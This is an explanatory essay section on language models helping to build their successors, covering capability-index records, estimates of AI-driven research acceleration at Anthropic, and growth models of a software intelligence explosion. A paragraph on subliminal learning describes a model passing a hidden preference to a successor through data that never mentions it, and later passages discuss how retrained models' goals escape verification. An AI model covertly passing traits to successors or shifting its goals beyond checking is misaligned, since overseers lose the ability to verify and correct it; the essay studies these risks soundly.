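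## Language models that help to build their successors

The coding agents that rewrote their own programs left their language models unchanged. Making a new model counts as a whole generation, the largest kind of step. Language models now do a growing share of that work, which makes them the closest existing thing to the machine Good described, which could design a better machine.

### Counting the generations

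The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch set it by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and no score on it marks the human level.

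The table lists each model that had the highest score of any model when it came out, starting with GPT-4.

| Model | Company | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | April 2024 | 127.6 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 128.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 136.6 |
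| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | March 2025 | 144.6 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | June 2025 | 147.5 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | October 2025 | 150.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | November 2025 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | February 2026 | 156.2 |
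| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | March 2026 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 162.5 |

Epoch keeps separate records for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and for other models. The two lists contain 23 models, but five of them, including GPT-4.5, were already behind the best reasoning model when they came out. That leaves 18 record-setting models in 39 months.

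Two more models have since taken the lead. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 167 points in September 2026, and a chart of Epoch's data by the science-communication group Globaia puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November. The count is therefore at least 20, and slightly higher if another model led briefly in between. Epoch recalculates the index as it adds models and benchmarks, so scores from different dates don't match exactly. GPT-4 has only 122 points in Globaia's version, which suggests that part of the jump to 174 comes from the recalculation.

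The count includes very different kinds of step. OpenAI's o3-pro, for example, was a version of o3 that spent longer on each answer. The median gain in the table is about 2 points, while Epoch AI's 90% uncertainty range for each of the latest leaders is about 6 points wide, so some of these models may never have been the best. The lead also changes much more often than it used to. GPT-4 kept it for about a year, and according to Epoch, no later model has kept it for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* puts the median time in the lead since then at about seven weeks.

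Public releases also leave out some generations. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 and was using internally before any release. A company could therefore go through several generations for each one it releases.

Each generation also involves a long series of weight updates. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta gave a schedule of 1.2 million updates for its largest model. If all 20 leaders had needed that many, the total would be 24 million. Even that may overstate the longest chain of updates, because a model that starts from random weights begins a new chain. Companies rarely publish such figures for their best models, but this rough estimate suggests that language models reached their present abilities in far fewer than a billion sequential steps,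 even counting every weight update.

### Why the records do not form one chain

In nine of the table's 17 lead changes, the new leader came from a different company. For example, Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, but GPT-4 didn't build it. Rival companies learn from each other's publications and products, but they generally can't use each other's private code or weights. OpenAI made 14 of the 20 leaders, Anthropic four and Google DeepMind two, so no company has a line of more than 14 record-setting models.

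People also made the main decisions in each generation, such as which ideas to test, what data to use and how much to spend. Yampolskiy calls this indirect improvement.

Much of the progress came from larger inputs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that over the past decade the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year, and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency, which rises as programs need less computation to reach a given level of performance, grows about threefold a year. If these rates held from GPT-4's release to November 2026, companies' computing power grew about 126-fold, and the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 56. All three rates are uncertain, and only the third reflects better program design.

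Genewein and colleagues compare three ways an AI can help build its successor with the ways human abilities grew. An AI can change the code and design of the next system, which they call genetic improvement. It can also produce data that the next model learns from, such as proofs, tools and worked solutions. They call this memetic improvement, after the spread of ideas in a culture. AlphaZero improved this way while its design stayed fixed. Finally, copies of an AI can divide up work and specialise. Genewein and colleagues suspect that the genetic route could matter more for AI than it has for people since *Homo sapiens* appeared, because an AI can access its own design quickly and in detail.

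A model that generates training data for its successor can pass on preferences as well as skills. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers, and it came to prefer owls too, although the data never mentioned them. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different base models. Successive models from one company could therefore inherit a quirk that nobody would notice by reading the training data.

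### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has published the most detailed figures. In *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), it reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

This measures volume. A person may still have chosen the task and checked the result, and the most important decision in an experiment may take up only a few lines of code. If writing code takes 30% of a researcher's time and AI reduces that time to nothing, the researcher would work only about 1.4 times as fast.

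In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leads" refers to one level on a scale of automation, at which Claude still works under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which could have biased them. The estimate also measures Claude's share of the work, which can differ from its share of the progress because one good idea can contribute more to progress than a hundred routine experiments.

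OpenAI announced the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It used the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

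### Whether AI has doubled the pace

None of these figures shows how much sooner the next model arrives because of AI. A threshold in Anthropic's safety rules, its Responsible Scaling Policy, comes closer to measuring this. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold when progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and it is plausible that AI's own research caused the acceleration, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

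In September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration. By early November, it had said in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The main outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

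The pace of research can double without AI doing most of the research. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 1.9, then AI supplies more than half of the extra 0.9, which is at least 0.45 out of 1.9, or about a quarter of present progress. This calculation assumes that the contributions add up, but it fits METR's finding that people remain in control and mostly use the models as research assistants.

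Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model gave much higher estimates, and on average thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Such estimates are hard to trust. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find it hard to give calibrated answers. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools are far better now, but people may still misjudge their effect.

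Both estimates could also be roughly right. If AI does half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job takes 54% as long, a speed-up of about 1.85 times. The unchanged half might consist of waiting for experiments to finish or deciding what to try next.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results from public models alone could also be explained by a sudden jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Including the recent internal models makes this explanation less plausible and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

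In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had passed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it hard to say by how much.

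Both views fit within the confidence interval. Outsiders are also unlikely to settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that the details would help other developers go faster. On the available evidence, AI is making an important contribution to its successors, and a sustained doubling is plausible but unproven. Whether such a loop could continue on its own depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

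### A few large changes or many small ones

A new generation of language models combines changes to the algorithms, data and training. In their debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what such a set of changes would include.

Hanson argued from economic history that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, each useful in a limited setting, and that even famous inventions need many such improvements before they are worth much. He later added that the distribution of citations looks similar across fields, whereas citations should be unusually concentrated in AI if a few papers mattered far more there than elsewhere. On this view, an AI would need a long series of modest improvements to pass human intelligence, and no single discovery would put its owner far ahead.

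Yudkowsky gave more weight to deep insights, by which he meant knowledge that makes many problems easier to solve. Someone who knows calculus, for example, can solve thousands of problems that would otherwise each need a clever trick. He expected intelligence to depend on such insights, so a few of them might make an AI much more intelligent.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested where the gains in language models had come from. An earlier study had estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms reduced the computation needed to train a model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000. A gain that large could come from about 1,000 improvements of 1% each, or from 14 or 15 doublings of efficiency.

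The researchers began with ablations, removing one innovation at a time from a small modern model and measuring how much more computation it then needed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in total. They estimated from other studies that the remaining ones added less than another tenfold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained. The innovations' combined gain was also smaller than the product of their separate gains, which counts against Turchin's assumption that gains from different sources multiply.

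Gundlach and colleagues then compared a modern transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, with two other designs at increasing amounts of computation. One was a "retro" transformer without the main improvements made since 2017, and the other was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one piece at a time. The modern transformer's lead over the retro version stayed much the same as the models grew, but its lead over the LSTM kept increasing. By extrapolating this trend to the largest models of 2023, the researchers could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

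This supports Yudkowsky's view for those years, since one change did more than all the others. Genewein and colleagues instead argue that algorithmic efficiency has grown mainly through many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. The experiments are stronger evidence about early language models because they measure the innovations separately and at several scales. But the large figure depends on extrapolation, is still only a third of the original estimate, and covers only the first stage of training.

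The result also shows that the size of a step depends on how much computation is used. Suppose an innovation's advantage grows with the fifth root of the computation. If it saves half the computation in a small experiment, it will save 95% in a run 100,000 times as large. The transformer became such a large step partly because companies kept spending more on training, through a long series of ordinary decisions.

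The ECI suggests a similar mixture since 2023. Two of the 17 steps in the table, o1-mini and o1, accounted for 12.7 of the 36.3 points gained, or 35%. They were the first reasoning models to take the lead. OpenAI trained them by reinforcement learning to think before answering, and they used more computing power for each answer. Epoch AI finds that progress became 90% faster in about April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and reinforcement learning came into heavier use. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year for reasoning models and by 6 for others.

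After o1, the next 11 leaders gained an average of 1.8 points each. This looks like one large change followed by many smaller ones that built on it. If the pattern continues, an AI that can do only well-defined tasks might greatly speed up the small changes but still depend on people for the next large one. As McCandlish understood it, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

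### Whether a network can edit itself

Critics argue that a language model can't rewrite itself as Yudkowsky's seed AI would, because its abilities lie in billions or trillions of weights that nobody designed. Ordinary software separates instructions from data and has parts with known purposes, but training mixes everything together, so a change that improves one skill may alter many others. Checking that the change hasn't shifted the model's goals might be as complicated as the weights.

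The critics also doubt that a model could work out the right changes by reflection. Training finds them by running the network on examples, measuring its errors and calculating how much each weight contributed. A model that tried to predict the changes without that calculation would probably need just as much computation. On this view, a better model has to come from research and retraining, which take a lot of time and money.

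One reply is that the weights are more like compiled code, the unreadable form in which a computer runs a program. The readable source code is the software that defines the network, collects the data, runs the training and uses the finished model. A language model can edit all of this software, and the Darwin Gödel Machine has already rewritten the part that uses the finished model.

Researchers can also make some changes by editing the weights directly. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and its answers about the tower's surroundings changed to match. A more capable AI might learn to predict the effects of larger edits, much as AI learned to predict the shapes of proteins. However, changing one fact is much easier than improving how a model reasons, which training already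 does well.

A model can also become more capable by making tools, without changing its weights. People are very bad at solving large logic puzzles in their heads, but they have written programs that solve puzzles with thousands of variables. A model could also make itself faster through changes such as faster arithmetic or better use of a chip's memory. These speedups are fairly safe because they leave the model's answers almost unchanged, but they may soon run out.

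The critics are right about direct editing, at least for now, but the replies show that recursive self-improvement doesn't depend on it. Opacity mainly changes how large and expensive each step is. If a search for a better design took 3,000 training runs at $2 million each, it would cost $6 billion. Small trial runs are much cheaper, but Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that a test at one small size can greatly underestimate the benefit of a change like the transformer. An AI researcher would have to test designs at several sizes to see which one gains more as size increases.

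Retraining also rules out very long chains. A company that produced a new generation every month would need 83 million years to produce a billion. A line of 20 generations would have a 99% chance of keeping its goals if each generation had an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of failure. People could also test every model before it helped to build the next.

But nobody knows how to show that retraining is even that reliable. A seed AI could copy its goals exactly into its next version, but a retrained model has to learn its goals again, and, as Salib argued, its predecessor can't check them by reading the weights. Opacity therefore makes each step harder to verify, even though it shortens the chain.

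### Where models already exceed experts

Language models began to outperform specialists on some tests before they did much AI research. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that o1 had correctly answered about 78% of a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, compared with about 70% for experts with doctorates in the relevant fields. A year later, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest, while the best human team solved 11. These results are weak evidence of research ability, because exams and contests have short questions with definite answers.

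Language models have since become much better at mathematics. The hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems, contains research-level problems that can take a specialist weeks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored less than 10% on that tier, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 88%. Only three new versions of Claude Opus came between them. OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra in September, along with two new results on the gaps between prime numbers. Hardly any mathematician could match these scores alone, because the problems come from so many specialities.

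Models have also taken on problems that no person had solved. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the equations that govern fluid flow, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from one batch of work, and a proposed proof of a well-known conjecture about quantum computers. Many of these come with versions that a computer can check, but others are only candidates until mathematicians study them. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its newest model solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can verify.

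In software, AI most clearly surpasses humans in speed and volume. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI that translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and another that found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux and drafted fixes for them. Models are less dependable at ordinary office work on a computer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a benchmark of such tasks, at about 40 minutes per task.

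Most of the rise in general capability came before AI had a leading role in research. Claude Fable 5 scores 36 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI. The best models had gained 16 of those points by February 2025, when Claude was only beginning to write a noticeable share of Anthropic's code, and 30 by February 2026, when Claude led less than 1% of the company's research. People made the decisive choices in that period and had much more computing power each year.

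The greatest successes in mathematics came later, when models were writing most of Anthropic's code and leading a growing part of its research. AI's contribution to building these models may have brought those successes forward by some months. But models had already passed experts on science questions and in programming contests with little such help, after the leading model had changed about ten times since GPT-4. Passing the best people at nearly all intellectual work is a much higher standard. No model has met it, and the companies that build them still rely on people to decide what to research.

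## Growth models of software that improves itself

Economists and forecasters who model self-improving AI usually track software efficiency and rarely count rewrites or generations. Software efficiency doubles when a company needs half as much computing power to produce an equally capable AI. One doubling may come from a single new algorithm or from thousands of small edits. The growth models treat both alike, so forecasters can estimate how fast an AI would improve without defining what counts as one self-modification.

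### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

The question behind these models, which Yudkowsky posed in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, is how much an AI would gain by using its intelligence to become more intelligent. It might find better algorithms or obtain faster computers, then use its added intelligence to do so again. Yudkowsky called the gain from this cycle the return on cognitive reinvestment and thought the dispute over Good's intelligence explosion depended mainly on its size.

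He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. If each neutron leads to *k* new ones on average, the reaction dies out when *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially when *k* is above 1. In Fermi's reactor *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down 28 minutes later.

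Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. If *k* had been 1.0006 without them, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. Either way, a doubling takes about 1,160 generations of neutrons, so the faster reactor would go through the same number of steps 1,200 times as quickly. An AI could likewise go through the same number of steps quickly or slowly, though Yudkowsky didn't offer the reactor as evidence about AI.

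He described three ways that reinvestment might go. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns grow only with the logarithm of the work. An AI that put 1,000 units of work into improving itself would gain about 6.908 units, and reinvesting those would raise its gain to only 6.915. Further rounds would add almost nothing, however many times the AI modified itself. In an "intelligence combustion", AIs gradually speed up the growth of the whole economy, whose doubling time might fall to between a month and a year. In an "intelligence explosion", one AI reinvests its gains almost immediately by rewriting its software or getting access to more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

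*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates three quantities that *k* combines: how much a better AI raises the productivity of later research, how quickly further progress becomes harder, and how long an improvement takes to feed back into research. A simpler model leaves out the delay and uses only one number.

### How long each doubling takes

Let *E* be all the research effort that has gone into a kind of software so far, and *S* the software's efficiency. In suitable units,

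*S* = *E*^*r*.

The returns parameter *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles once. If *r* is 2, efficiency doubles twice each time cumulative effort doubles. If *r* is 0.5, cumulative effort must double twice for efficiency to double once.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient gets twice as much research out of the same chips, so the effort supplied each month is proportional to *S*. To double *S*, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), which means that each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before. But the software also supplies effort twice as fast as it did. Each doubling therefore takes

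2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. The table shows ten doublings, the first of which takes time *T*.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.04*T* | 3.3*T* |
| 1 | 1 | *T* | 10*T* |
| 0.5 | 2 | 512*T* | 1,023*T* |

If the first doubling of software efficiency took six months, ten doublings would take about 20 months with *r* at 2, five years with *r* at 1, and 511 years with *r* at 0.5. In every case, the software would become 1,024 times as efficient. The speed of a takeoff therefore doesn't indicate how many steps it takes.

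When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many would fit into a finite time, about 3.4*T* if *r* is 2. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth. They expect physical limits to flatten any such curve into an S-shape long before it reaches infinity, but they say nobody knows when those limits would matter for AI research. Chalmers's series of machines, each built in half the time the last one took, is the extreme case in which *r* is infinite and improvements never get harder to find.

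When *r* is below 1, progress slows down even though AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that machines able to design better machines need not bring an intelligence explosion if ideas become harder to find fast enough, although Good thought they "unquestionably" would. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research.

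### How large *r* may be

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published two papers on this question in 2025. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) examined how much past research had improved AI algorithms. They concluded that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, meaning that *r* in the simple model could be above 1.

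Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. In the simple model, ten doublings would take about 2.5*T* at *r* = 3.6, 6.3*T* at *r* = 1.2 and 18,000*T* at *r* = 0.4. If the first doubling took a month, all ten could take from 11 weeks to 1,500 years. The range is therefore too wide to rule out much, although the middle value suggests acceleration.

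They also estimated that software could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten, or about 20 to 53 doublings, after AI had automated AI research. They gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress at recent rates would happen in less than a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

The estimate of how much software can still improve rests largely on interviews in which people guessed how much more efficient than the human brain it could become. Others reviewed the results. One of the paper's two writers accepted in a comment that the uncertainty was far wider than the range in the model, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. The figure of 53 doublings is therefore a guess about where improvement might stop, and it may be much too low.

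### The milestones of AI 2027

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) accompanies AI 2027, a detailed story about how AI might develop. The forecast assumes that a company has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and that nobody increases the computing power used for training after that. It divides the route to superhuman intelligence into milestones, then estimates how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without help from AI, and how much AI would speed them up.

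| Milestone | Median date | Speed-up of software progress | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 times | 4 years (15% chance of none) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 times | – |

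The three gaps add up to 118 years of human work, which the forecast compresses into 13 months. Because the gaps are measured in years of work rather than self-modifications, the forecast would be the same whether nineteen years of research contained a dozen discoveries or a million code changes.

The forecast depends heavily on judgement, as its first speed-up shows. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that superhuman coders would make coding about a hundred times faster, but expected research to speed up only fivefold, because people would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. Even the fivefold gain would require researchers to change how they worked to take advantage of the faster coding.

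The later estimates are even less certain. For the last gap, the 80% range runs from 2.4 years of human work to a million years. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note that the forecast relied substantially on intuition. By then they had replaced it with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model, largely because its developers expected smaller speed-ups before that point.

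### Whether the feedback is already self-sustaining

The simple model assumes that research effort doubles whenever software efficiency does. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, instead tried to work out how strongly effort responds today. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI alone is enough to keep speeding up progress, without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. In their model, this happens when

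(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1.

The return to research plays the same role as *r*. They estimated it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort both seemed to be roughly tripling each year, so they set the return to 1. They used 6.5 for the response of capability to efficiency, based on the relation between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Doubling efficiency then adds about 4.5 points.

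The remaining number, the proportional increase in research effort from each additional ECI point, has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. One doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, which at that rate would roughly double research effort, as the simple model assumes.

One estimate of the actual increase comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When 3.7 Sonnet was released, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

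At 9%, doubling efficiency raises research effort by just under half. If staff and chips stopped growing, each doubling would take about 1.35 times as long as the last, and ten doublings would take 56*T* instead of 10*T*. This is compatible with the recent acceleration at Anthropic, whose models' scores on the company's own version of the ECI have been rising almost twice as fast as before. AI can speed up research a great deal while the company still needs more people and chips to keep the pace rising.

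The result, however, depends heavily on which estimates are used. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every part of development is counted. That lowers the threshold in their formula to about 7%, so the feedback would already be self-sustaining. Another estimate they list, 2.5-fold growth, raises the threshold to 18%. The 9% is just as uncertain. They think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would give only about 4% per point. But they also think the response has been getting stronger, and an average over 16 points would hide any recent increase.

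They also left out the growth in AI researchers' computing power, because companies don't publish what they spend on it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Including such growth would raise the estimate of research effort, which would lower the estimated return to research and make the threshold harder to reach.

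In a note for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the nine, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. On present evidence, the feedback is probably not self-sustaining, but a modest change in any of the three numbers could reverse that conclusion.

### Whether experiments and computing power set the pace

The most serious objection to a software explosion is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other runs that didn't directly produce a released model. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting. It is unclear how far extra thinking can replace experiments, and an attempt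 by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu to measure this was inconclusive.

Eth and Davidson considered this objection, along with the fact that training a new model from scratch takes months, and thought it might be possible to get around both problems. They argue that because better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, both could keep getting faster on the same chips.

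Their reply works for training time. If every doubling of efficiency needed its own three-month run, ten doublings would take at least two and a half years, however clever the AI was. If each doubling instead halved the length of the next run, all the runs together would take less than six months. But a company that uses its efficiency gains to shorten runs can't also use them to train more capable models.

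A harder problem comes from Gundlach and colleagues' finding that some algorithms bring large gains only when companies use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability is

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is now training compute. If *T* stays at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises *C* from 1,000 to 10,000. Any further rise in *A* adds nothing until the company gets more chips. Their answer is that researchers may have found algorithms of this kind because computing power kept growing and made them worth looking for. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that suit it. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a large scale.

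Progress can also stall if AI improves only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. After that process's efficiency doubles ten times, it costs almost nothing, but training as a whole is still not quite twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven progress to cause "growth spurts", which last until the neglected part limits further gains.

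More capable AI also earns money that can buy more chips, so the supply can grow. Adding chips takes longer than rewriting software, and people can block it. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

The objection casts doubt on forecasts that assume a fixed supply of chips and predict a takeoff within months. It is weaker against the claim that a modest number of improvements could take AI past human intelligence, because a shortage of chips mainly makes each improvement slower or less useful.

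### Searching through a million programs

These models assume that researchers will keep finding improvements with a predictable amount of effort. But there are so many possible programs that an AI might have to try an enormous number of rewrites before finding a good one. *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) used a simulation to show that recursive improvement could, in principle, avoid such a long search.

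Each program in the simulation is a list of probabilities of writing various other programs. The system starts with one program, which writes a candidate. If the candidate has a better score, it replaces the current program and writes the next candidate. Otherwise, the current program tries again. A program's score is the expected number of attempts needed to reach the best program from there, with lower scores being better, so a program ranks highly if it is likely to write good successors.

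Wang's small example has four programs. The best one has a score of 0. The second writes the best program 75% of the time, so its score is 1/0.75, or about 1.33. The third picks any of the four at random and has a score of about 2.67. The fourth never writes the best program directly, but it writes the second 58% of the time, which gives it a score of about 3.06.

Wang then ran the procedure on random sets of up to 2²⁰ programs, or about a million. The starting program could write any program in the set, but each of the others could write only 10 to 100. The expected number of attempts grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of programs, so each doubling of the set added about the same number of attempts. In the largest sets, guessing at random would have taken about a million attempts on average. If the pattern continued, a set of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs would need only about 50 times as many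 attempts as a set of 2²⁰.

The setting is too artificial to support that extrapolation for real software. The programs only write one another, and they keep no memory of earlier attempts. Most importantly, the system receives the correct scores in advance, and Wang notes that calculating them takes longer than finding the best program by checking every one. A real AI would have to estimate which of its possible successors would make good ancestors, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine tries to do. The simulation shows that the size of the search space doesn't by itself require a long chain if the AI has a reliable guide.

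### From doublings to superhuman intelligence

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, gives a rough idea of how many separate changes make up a doubling. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. That is about five doublings, or about 16 improvements per doubling, with an average gain of 4.4% per improvement. AI agents had contributed little. Each 1% gain took people about 16 hours, most of which went into ideas that failed.

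At 16 successful changes per doubling, Davidson and Houlden's range of 20 to 53 doublings would take roughly 320 to 860 changes. The comparison is loose, because a contest with one small model and a fixed target may be a poor guide to the best AI systems, and improvements may get smaller as the easy ones run out. But even at the top of the range, needing a billion changes would mean about 19 million per doubling, with an average gain of only a few parts in a hundred million per change.

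No growth model gives the number of doublings in software efficiency between human-level and superhuman intelligence. Software efficiency measures how much computing power a given ability requires. After ten doublings, a company could run 1,024 times as many copies of the same AI or train a more capable one, but neither the copies nor the new AI would be certain to surpass the best people at nearly all intellectual work.

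Doublings can be converted into ECI points only roughly. Cunningham and colleagues' conversion equates the 36 points between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 with about eight doublings of efficiency or training compute. Genewein and colleagues' combined growth rate for algorithms and hardware, about tenfold a year, gives about 11 doublings over the time between the two models. Neither estimate can be extended to superhuman intelligence, because no ECI score is defined as superhuman.

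Kokotajlo and Lifland define artificial superintelligence as AI that is twice as far beyond the best human professional, at every cognitive task, as that person is beyond the median professional. But they measure the distance to it in years of human research, which they had to guess. The human brain is less than two doublings larger than a chimpanzee's, but nobody knows how much of the difference in ability comes from size, so biology doesn't settle the matter either.

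The number may also differ between abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Progress could accelerate in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the results, while an AI's judgement in messier fields improves slowly for lack of data. Ten doublings might then be more than enough for superhuman programming but far too few for superhuman ability at nearly everything.
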